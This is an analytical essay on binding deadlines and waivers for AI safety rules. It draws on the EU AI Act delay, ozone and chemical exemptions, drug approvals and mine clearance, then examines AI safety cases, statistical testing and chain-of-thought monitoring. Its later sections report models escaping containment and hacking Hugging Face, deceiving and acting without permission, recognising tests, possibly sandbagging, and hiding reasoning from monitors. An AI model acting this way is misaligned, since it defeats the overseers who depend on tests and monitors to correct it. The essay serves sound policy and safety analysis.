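The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before selling one, a company has to manage its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

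The main reason was that the authorities weren't ready. The Act relies on technical standards to tell companies in detail how to comply, and the European standards bodies were well behind schedule, so companies would have had to meet the requirements before the standards were finished. Some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the duties. Business groups had also been asking for a delay for some time.

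The European Commission first proposed that the duties apply some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can now plan for a known day, and late standards can't postpone the duties any further by themselves. The EU has just passed a law to move the dates, and it would have to pass another to move them again.

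The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Most systems that companies start selling in the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside the rules after December 2027. An AI halt would have the same loophole if it covered only models released after it began.

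The high-risk duties mostly concern ordinary business software, not dangerous frontier models, and the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. But the delay is the most direct evidence so far of how lawmakers treat an approaching deadline for AI safety rules. The strict rule would have taken effect by default unless both the Parliament and the member states approved a new law to prevent it, and they did so in time.

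### What the rules that held have in common

| Rule | Outcome | Who could prevent it | How many it affected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| US repair limits | Routine, with a few exceptions a year | The NRC | One plant |
| Japan, 2020–2022 | Held for every late reactor | The regulator | One or a few reactors |
| Japan, Onagawa 2 in 2026 | The regulator moved the date | The regulator | One reactor, after 11 of 12 had missed the old date |
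| Clean Air Act | Took effect, sometimes years late | The EPA within narrow limits, or Congress | One area or a group of areas |
| Hazardous-waste bans | The EPA mostly acted in time | The EPA for up to two years, or Congress | A whole industry |
| Hazardous-waste sites | Took effect | Congress | Every site that had not certified |
| US budget cuts, 2013 | Took effect, then weakened each year | Congress and the president | Most of the government |
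| US budget cuts under the 2010 law | Cancelled every time | Congress and the president | Many programmes |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed before they began | EU lawmakers | Thousands of companies |

Most of the stops that took effect when due depended on a fact that was easy to check, such as whether a diesel starts or a control centre has passed inspection. Whether an AI filter is good enough is harder to judge, so a developer's halt will probably cause more argument than Sendai's did.

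It was also usually clear how to comply. Engineers know how to repair a diesel, and the owners of waste sites knew which certificates they needed. European companies, however, lacked the standards they needed to work out how to comply. Japan's operators knew what to build, but nearly all of them needed more than five years, and the regulator eventually treated that as a fault in the rule. If most frontier developers overran a six-month limit, the authority would face the same pressure to lengthen it, whether the limit was unrealistic or the developers had started late.

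The number of people affected also seems to matter. When Sendai stopped, other power stations could make up the electricity. A halt at one AI developer would be similar if customers could switch to a rival's model, but much harder to sustain if every leading developer reached its limit in the same month. Still, a wide effect doesn't always defeat a stop, since the waste-site rule affected most of an industry on a single day and held. Perhaps rules hold mainly where the stakes are low enough for officials to tolerate a stop, in which case clearer tests and smaller steps would help less than these comparisons suggest.

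The rules that held did so despite exceptions, because the exceptions were narrow. The NRC uses its discretion for one plant with one problem, and the EPA can extend an ozone deadline only twice. The greater threat was a change to the rule itself shortly before a stop was due. Japan let plants whose five years were already running benefit from its relaxed deadlines. If it had not, Onagawa 2 would have had to stop in December 2026.

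## Whether temporary waivers end

A halt that begins on time still achieves little if the developer then receives one waiver after another. As calculated earlier, a board that rarely refuses can stretch a 90-day waiver to years, but the record of real authorities is mixed. Governments have long granted temporary exceptions to farmers, chemical users and drug companies, and to countries that were late in clearing landmines. Some shrank to nothing, while others ran years past the original deadline.

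### Methyl bromide and the yearly exemption

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting. Because it destroys ozone, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it after 1 January 2005, and developing countries ten years later. A country could still ask for a "critical-use exemption" for a particular crop if it had no workable substitute, could not meet the need from existing stocks and was researching alternatives.

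Each exemption covered a fixed number of tonnes for a given year. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), from the treaty's expert panel, describes Canada's last request, made in early 2024, for 2.85 tonnes to treat soil at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. An expert committee asked Canada questions, compared the request with the amount approved for 2024 and recommended it in full. The treaty's members then approved it at their annual meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that Canada had promised not to ask for any more in 2026.

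An undecided request gave a country no right to produce or import anything, so delay hurt the applicant.

| Year | Tonnes approved, developed countries | Tonnes approved, developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 |
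| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 0 |

Developed countries' exemptions from the methyl bromide ban fell by about a third each year until 2014, when the total was 97% below its starting point. At first the exemptions had looked like a way round the ban. The United States alone received 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about 37% of the 1991 baseline of 25,528 tonnes given in *Other Regulatory Information*, a US government page. Down To Earth (2004) reported that developed countries had won their extensions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed.

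The reviewers made only a small part of this reduction directly. From 2005 to 2013, developed countries asked for about 68,700 tonnes and received about 59,000, a cut of 14%. The rest of the reduction came from countries asking for less each year. They had to submit national plans to end the use, and the panel compared each new request with the last approval, which made it awkward to ask for more.

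Yearly renewal did not always have this effect. Australia's exemption was about 31 tonnes for 2014 and still 29 tonnes for 2023, then fell to zero for 2024. Canada's stayed at 5.3 tonnes from 2015 to 2020. Growers on Prince Edward Island weren't allowed to use any of the main replacement fumigants because of concern about groundwater, so one environmental rule prolonged an exemption from another. Annual review could push growers to adopt a permitted substitute, but it could do little where none was permitted.

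The tonnages also overstate how fast farmers changed their methods, because the treaty limits production and imports but not existing stocks. American companies had nearly 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004. TEAP warns that a falling exemption is not direct proof that growers have switched.

The treaty's other exemption for methyl bromide has no end date. It lets countries use the gas without limit to kill pests in traded goods, either for quarantine or just before shipment. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the phase-out of the critical uses as complete, with no new requests in 2026, but puts reported quarantine and pre-shipment use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The panel thinks several alternatives work at least as well for most pre-shipment treatments. The two exemptions aren't fully comparable, since an importing country may insist on fumigation with methyl bromide. Still, New Zealand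 cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024 after tightening its own rules, partly by moving some fumigation to India.

A permanent exemption can also cover uses that would have ended under a temporary one. The United States is the only country that classifies soil treatment for nursery crops as quarantine use. Other countries classified the same treatment as a critical use and phased it out.

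### Chromium trioxide and the undecided application

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, also combines a ban with permission to continue. *Inclusion of substances in Annex XIV* (2007), the article covering the most dangerous listed substances, requires a "sunset date" after which nobody may use each one without an authorisation. Companies that want to continue must apply at least 18 months before that date. The European Chemicals Agency's committees then assess the risks and the alternatives, and the European Commission decides.

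A company that applied in time may carry on until the Commission decides, however long that takes. Similarly, an authorisation due for renewal remains valid past its review date if the holder submitted a review report on time and the Commission hasn't yet ruled.

Chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, is used to plate metal and protect aircraft parts. Its sunset date was 21 September 2017. A group of suppliers had applied in time on behalf of many customers.

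| Period | Why the customers could continue | Did the authorisation's conditions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to December 2020 | The Commission had not decided | No |
| December 2020 to April 2023 | The Commission had granted an authorisation | Yes |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | The EU's Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation but kept it in effect for a year | Yes |
| From April 2024 | The application was undecided again | No |

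The European Parliament had brought the case. According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), the ruling requires applicants to describe each use precisely enough that any remaining doubt about suitable alternatives is negligible. This puts the burden of proof on the company. The company failed to meet that burden, but the immediate result was that its customers kept using the chemical. The monitoring and other conditions in the annulled decision no longer bound them, although general workplace-safety law still did. The Commission notes that in an earlier, similar case the holder chose to keep to at least some of its conditions.

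By May 2025, more than seven and a half years after the sunset date, the Commission had not made a new decision. For over half of that time, the customers had relied on a pending application, with no authorisation in force.

The backlog had several causes. The Commission says it received far more applications than it could handle. After the ruling, it found that 12 other pending applications lacked a complete analysis of alternatives, and it asked those companies for more information instead of refusing the applications. The two main groups of users had meanwhile filed review reports, which the annulment turned into new applications. These counted as late, so they gave no right to continue. If the Commission refused the original application, the users would have to stop until it ruled on the new ones. A refusal would disrupt many businesses at once, so the Commission has a reason to delay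 it.

REACH allows the Commission to act faster. Under *Granting of authorisations* (2016), it can withdraw an authorisation if a suitable alternative appears, and suspend one during a review if there is a serious and immediate risk. But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and they apply to an authorisation, which these users no longer had.

### Drugs on the market before the proof

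America's drug regulator, the FDA, can approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under "accelerated approval", which began in 1992, the company shows that the drug changes something likely to predict a benefit, such as the size of a tumour. It must confirm the benefit in a later trial, by a date agreed with the FDA.

An accelerated drug approval has no expiry date. If the confirmatory trial is late, the drug stays on sale unless the company withdraws it or the FDA forces it to. Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, its confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

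*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) compared the agreed dates with when companies finished their trials. It found 177 required trials for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021, and companies had a median of 3.5 years to complete them. Of the 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late. Companies eventually met the requirement in 27 of these cases, typically a year after the deadline, and in three they withdrew the drug for that use. The other 24 were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

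*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general, gives a lower figure. In May 2022, 104 approvals had unfinished trials, and 35 of them (34%) were past their original completion dates. This count includes trials that weren't due yet and leaves out those that finished late, so 54% is the better estimate of how often companies miss the date. Trials for four of the approvals were between five and nearly 12 years overdue. Public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

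BioPharma Dive attributes some delays to changes in standard treatment and in who owned the drug. Selling the drug can also make the trial harder to run, because patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else. But *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which looked at 102 cancer approvals that companies eventually confirmed, also linked delays to the quality of the drug. Drugs with large benefits were confirmed sooner, and those that had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at the outset took longer. A drug regulator therefore has some reason to treat a late trial as a bad sign about the drug. The study left out drugs that never gained full approval, so it doesn't show how strong a warning a delay is for those.

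In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power to make sure a confirmatory trial is under way before approving a drug. The law also requires companies to report progress every six months and clarifies how the FDA can withdraw an approval when a trial finds no benefit, but it does not make approvals expire. It is too early to say whether the changes worked. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* checked 52 required studies in January 2024 and found five delayed and seven not started. About half of the drugs awaiting those seven studies had been approved in roughly the previous 13 months, so at least some reached the market after the law passed, with no trial begun.

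Regulators could set a maximum time for completing trials. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that China proposed a general limit of four years in 2023, whereas the FDA allowed more than five years for about a third of the American trials studied. The paper recommends setting the limit separately for each drug, because some trials take much longer than others.

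### Landmines and the extended deadline

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 gives each member ten years to clear the mined areas under its control. A country that can't finish may request up to ten more years, explaining why it is late and what the delay will mean for the people living there. The other members decide by majority vote. The treaty sets no limit on the number of extensions, but a country asking for another must report what it did during the previous one.

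The first deadlines fell in March 2009. Fifteen countries asked for more time at the members' meeting in November 2008, and all received it. Only Jordan, Nicaragua and Venezuela finished within that first extension. The other 12 each received at least one more, though Denmark, Mozambique and the United Kingdom (for the Falkland Islands) had finished by the end of 2020. Zimbabwe had received five extensions by 2017. The early ones lasted only about two years each, partly so that it could survey its minefields before committing to a longer plan.

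The treaty's members have little reason to refuse a country an extension. A refusal would put the country in breach of the treaty, but the mines would stay in the ground, and donors might be less willing to pay for clearing them. An extension at least obliges the country to publish a plan. Refusing an AI waiver, by contrast, can remove the danger, because the developer can switch its model off.

### Why some exceptions shrank and others lingered

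| Exception | What has to happen for it to end | Effect of an undecided request | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The year ends | None | From 16,050 tonnes to nothing in about 20 years |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | The treaty's members change the rule | No request needed | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| Chromium trioxide | The Commission refuses | Use continues | Still in use over seven years after the sunset date |
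| Accelerated approval | The FDA or the company withdraws it | No renewal needed | 54 of 100 trials late |
| Mine clearance | The country finishes the work | The mines remain either way | 12 of the first 15 countries needed a second extension |

There are too few cases to measure how much each feature contributed. Outside review explains the least about whether waivers ended, because experts or other governments examined the requests in every regime that required them. Two expert committees reviewed the chromium trioxide application, and the Court still found the analysis of alternatives inadequate.

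The treatment of undecided requests seems to have mattered more. A country that wanted methyl bromide needed a favourable decision in time, so it had good reason to send a complete application and answer questions quickly, whereas a company that had applied on time under REACH lost nothing while it waited. The stricter design in the invented ladder would avoid this problem by ending a waiver on its date even if an application is pending. With a backlog like the Commission's, though, it would close businesses that had done nothing wrong.

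Substitutes also helped end the exemptions for methyl bromide. Most users could eventually switch to other fumigants or growing methods, and their governments then stopped asking for exemptions. The last exempted tonnes were for growers who could not switch.

Another advantage of the methyl bromide exemptions was that the members could grant part of a request. They could approve 86 tonnes out of 100, then fewer the next year, without forcing a farm to close. The Commission and the FDA can attach conditions or narrow the uses they approve, but they usually face something closer to a yes-or-no choice about a product people already depend on.

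### What this means for AI waivers

The stricter design already has short terms and requires a favourable decision for each renewal. Drafters could also make each waiver narrower than the last, as with the methyl bromide exemptions. The first waiver might cover 200 hospitals, the second 100 and the third only hospitals with no other tool.

Outside review is less certain for AI. The methyl bromide panel had two decades to develop standard assumptions about doses and crops. An AI board would have much less information to guide its first few waiver decisions.

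Customers can often use an older model or a rival's, which makes it easier to refuse a waiver. The developer also needs a safeguard that someone knows how to build. Filters against help with biological weapons meet this condition reasonably well, because Anthropic has had one in place since 2025, but protection against state-backed thieves may not. A waiver for that protection could remain in place for a long time, as Canada's did, with the developer truthfully reporting each time that it has nothing better to use.

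The comparison with methyl bromide fails most clearly on the harm done during the waiver. A tonne of the gas did the same damage to the ozone layer in 2014 as in 2005, so a smaller exemption meant less harm. Reducing the number of exempt AI users may not reduce the risk if each of them has a more capable model.

Suppose the number of users falls by a third a year, as the methyl bromide tonnage did, while the risk per user doubles every four months, in line with the task horizon. After a year, the total risk would be more than five times as high (⅔ × 8). The board would have to cut the number of users by about 40% at every 90-day renewal to keep the total risk constant. Risk per user may grow much more slowly than the task horizon, but any growth would offset some of the cuts.

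A waiver could avoid most of this growth in risk by covering only one named version of a model. The developer could repair that version but not replace it with a stronger one. Some risk would still accumulate as outsiders found new ways around the interim measures, so each renewal would need new tests.

Freezing the model would also make the evidence more useful. A drug does not change during its trial, even if the trial takes 3.5 years, but a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A long study could therefore evaluate a model that the developer no longer sells. Evidence for an AI waiver has to be available within months and apply to the version people are using.

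Drafters would also have to watch for relabelling. A developer whose waiver is shrinking could move customers into a "research" programme or describe commercial work as internal testing, much as American nurseries kept using methyl bromide by classing it as quarantine use. Drafters could prevent this by writing the waiver to count everyone with access to the model, whatever the developer calls them. They would also need to limit the number of staff under the exception for safeguard work.

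## Whether a developer can show adequate safety by a fixed date

A board that refuses a waiver assumes the developer could have produced the evidence in time. In the invented ladder, the safety case is due on 1 July, four months after the model reaches rung 2. Outside experts can test a filter against a modest standard in that time. It is much harder to show that a model will almost never do something catastrophic, or that it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

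### What a safety case for a training run contains

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is ready to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case is harder to make for a training run, because the model changes during the run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The technical argument has three parts.

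| Part | What the developer has to argue | What it would do to support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The rewards do not teach the model to cheat | Check the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track how often the model recognises a test |
| Containment | A misbehaving model could not get out | Attack its own isolated test systems repeatedly, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter |
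| Monitoring | Staff would notice misbehaviour in time | Run a monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and set a time limit for answering its most serious alerts |

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

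Two of the rules are small versions of default-to-pause. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and OpenAI would keep a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermined the safety case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule from August, under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

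The safety case has no deadline, but the run can't continue without it, so a late one delays the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. The developer in the invented ladder, which is already selling its model, would need a separate safety argument for that use.

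OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. One reason, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, is that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will act in situations unlike those it trained on. He doubts they will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. During the Hugging Face attack, for instance, OpenAI's agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but ignored other limits they had learned in other settings. An engineer who has tested a wing under several loads can use physics to predict how it will behave under the loads in between, but an AI developer has no comparable way to use test results to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

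The guidelines are also very new. OpenAI was still putting them into practice at the end of September, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company restarted its paused frontier training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would put the company far ahead of current practice.

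### How many trials it takes to show a low failure rate

The earlier filter example needed 299 failed attacks in a row to support a claim of less than 1%. The same calculation works for any failure that a tester can recognise. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

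*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

| Rate the developer wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | More than 8 years |

If the developer finishes its filter at the end of May, it has just enough time before 1 July to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how people use the model and what a failure does. At a million tasks a day, it means 100 failures a day. The public might put up with 100 rude answers, but not with 100 attempts to break into other companies' computers.

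A developer can run more trials at once. At 100,000 trials a day, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes a month. That pace is realistic for short questions that a computer can grade, but much less realistic for an agent that works on each task for a day.

A filter that meets the standard can also fail a test that allows no failures. Suppose the standard is 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the filter's true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit. The filter still has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. With four months of trials (about 122,000), the developer could pass with up to six failures, and its chance of passing would rise to 88%. But the filter would have to be ready on the first day and stay unchanged throughout. If engineers repair it after a failure, the earlier trials no longer fully count, because they were run on a different filter.

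Layered safeguards may shorten the testing. Suppose 3,000 trials show that the model tries to escape in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The developer then orders the model to attempt 3,000 escapes inside a sealed test system, and the monitor catches them all, which shows that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one unnoticed attempt in a million tasks, after six days of testing instead of eight years. Each rate holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as staged ones. That assumption would fail if the model tried to escape mainly when it could hide its plan.

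### Why many trials can amount to few

The formula assumes that every trial is independent. In practice, a developer might write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times with small changes. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, those 30,000 runs are worth only 300, which is enough to rule out a rate of about 1 in 100. When runs of the same scenario are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

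*n*_effective = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750, and the developer can rule out only about 1 in 900.

The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 3,000 trials give evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If it recognises all of them, even eight years of trials would give none. The developer also can't be sure which tests the model recognised. OpenAI's guidelines call for "blocking thresholds" on test recognition. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested and current methods of auditing alignment to get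 worse. In an early set of example safety cases, Anthropic imagined a model whose developers couldn't rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Such a model might never appear to reach rung 2.

Trials can also mislead because they differ from real use. Thirty thousand five-minute trials, for example, are poor evidence of what an agent will do in its ninth hour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. It concluded that tests should match real use in both the kind and the length of task.

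Common faults are much easier to find than rare ones. If a model misleads its users in 5% of tasks, 100 independent trials have a 99% chance of revealing it at least once. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in the previous model and a greater tendency to push ahead without permission. Testing before a short deadline can therefore expose many bad models, even though there is too little time to show that a good one is very safe.

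### Whether people can still monitor the strongest models

Because trials have these limits, developers also try to see why a model acts as it does. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training does not directly encourage the model to hide anything there.

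Pachocki wrote in September that the method remained critical for studying the Astra models, but that OpenAI's evaluations showed the company could rely on it less and less. He gave three reasons. The models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are better at manipulating their own reasoning. And they have become much more capable without writing down any reasoning.

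OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined what causes the last two changes. It measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in model design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

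Evidence about one model may not apply to the next, which matters for any deadline. A monitor that caught 99% of staged attempts in March might miss far more than 1% by September if the developer released a stronger model in between.

Monitors can use other evidence too, and some results are encouraging. OpenAI's newer system also examines activity inside the model and the actions the model takes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI already knew what had happened. In the September escape, which is better evidence, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person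 began reviewing it three minutes later.

### Two yardsticks for capability

A deadline also needs a reliable way to decide when a model has become dangerous enough for the time limit to begin. The task horizon is becoming less useful for this with the most capable models. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could place an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only at 16 hours or more. A rule that shortened the time at a rung whenever the horizon doubled would have no reliable trigger for models that capable.

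On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common metric. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower score is better. The figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal, except the middle column, which is the geometric mean of *q* (assuming natural logarithms).

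| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The last row is an extrapolation. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this row is not the limit Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. He expects new abilities in that range but can't predict which ones, so nobody could write a test for them in advance.

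Perplexity is an incomplete trigger because it measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of progress in reasoning separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies because developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code. Microsoft has published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models, but Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. A regulator would need its own secret test set and a measure that doesn't depend on how a developer divides the text. Even then, a score would only indicate how capable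 a model might be, not whether it was safe. OpenAI accepts some of these limits and wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

### What follows from weak evidence

People who favour binding dates see these problems as the reason to pause by default. They can cite Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Delaying a halt may also make the evidence worse if each new model is harder to monitor than the last. A halt on stronger models would at least let testers finish studying the current one.

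Their opponents reply that a date nobody can meet amounts to a ban, or that developers will meet it only nominally, by defining failure narrowly and counting 100 versions of one scenario as 100 separate trials. OpenAI's dissent report is meant to catch such practices, but an employee writes it and executives judge the answer, so internal findings remain under pressure. Opponents can also point out that OpenAI discovered its long-task model's failures by letting staff use it. A halt on all internal use would have prevented that discovery, so the exception for safeguard work would need to include closely supervised trials.

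Which side is right depends on what the developer has to show. Six months is a reasonable time to demonstrate that a filter resists attack, that a test system contains a model, or that a monitor raises an alert within minutes. But more time wouldn't allow a developer to show that a model will never act against its users in an untested situation, unless researchers also found a way to test models that can recognise tests. A law that demanded such proof would impose a halt of unknown length, and legislators should debate it as one.

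### A required standard for monitoring

A narrower law could require evidence that people can see what a model is doing, rather than proof that it is safe. Under Pachocki's proposal, which takes this approach, developers would agree not to pass a common capability limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The limit would have no expiry date. A developer that missed the milestone would have to wait to build its next model but could keep selling its current one, so the limit would be easier to enforce than a halt that took a tool away from hospitals.

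For the model already on sale, the safety case due on 1 July could include a monitoring test. An outside evaluator might stage 299 harmful acts that the developer had not seen, and the monitor would have to catch every one within 15 minutes. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches more than 99% of similar acts. The test could take a day and would need repeating for each new model and whenever the model's training changed. The extra computing power needed for monitoring is significant but probably manageable, since OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

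Passing a monitoring test would not settle the largest doubts. Staged acts may be easier to spot than real ones, and an alert is of little use if the harm is done in seconds. A monitoring requirement could still halt development for a long time. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring research, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining.

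The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it enforceable. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's leaders have not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. The milestone also needs a minimum score. If a law required only "progress", a developer whose monitor went from catching 50% of staged attacks to 60% could claim to have complied.
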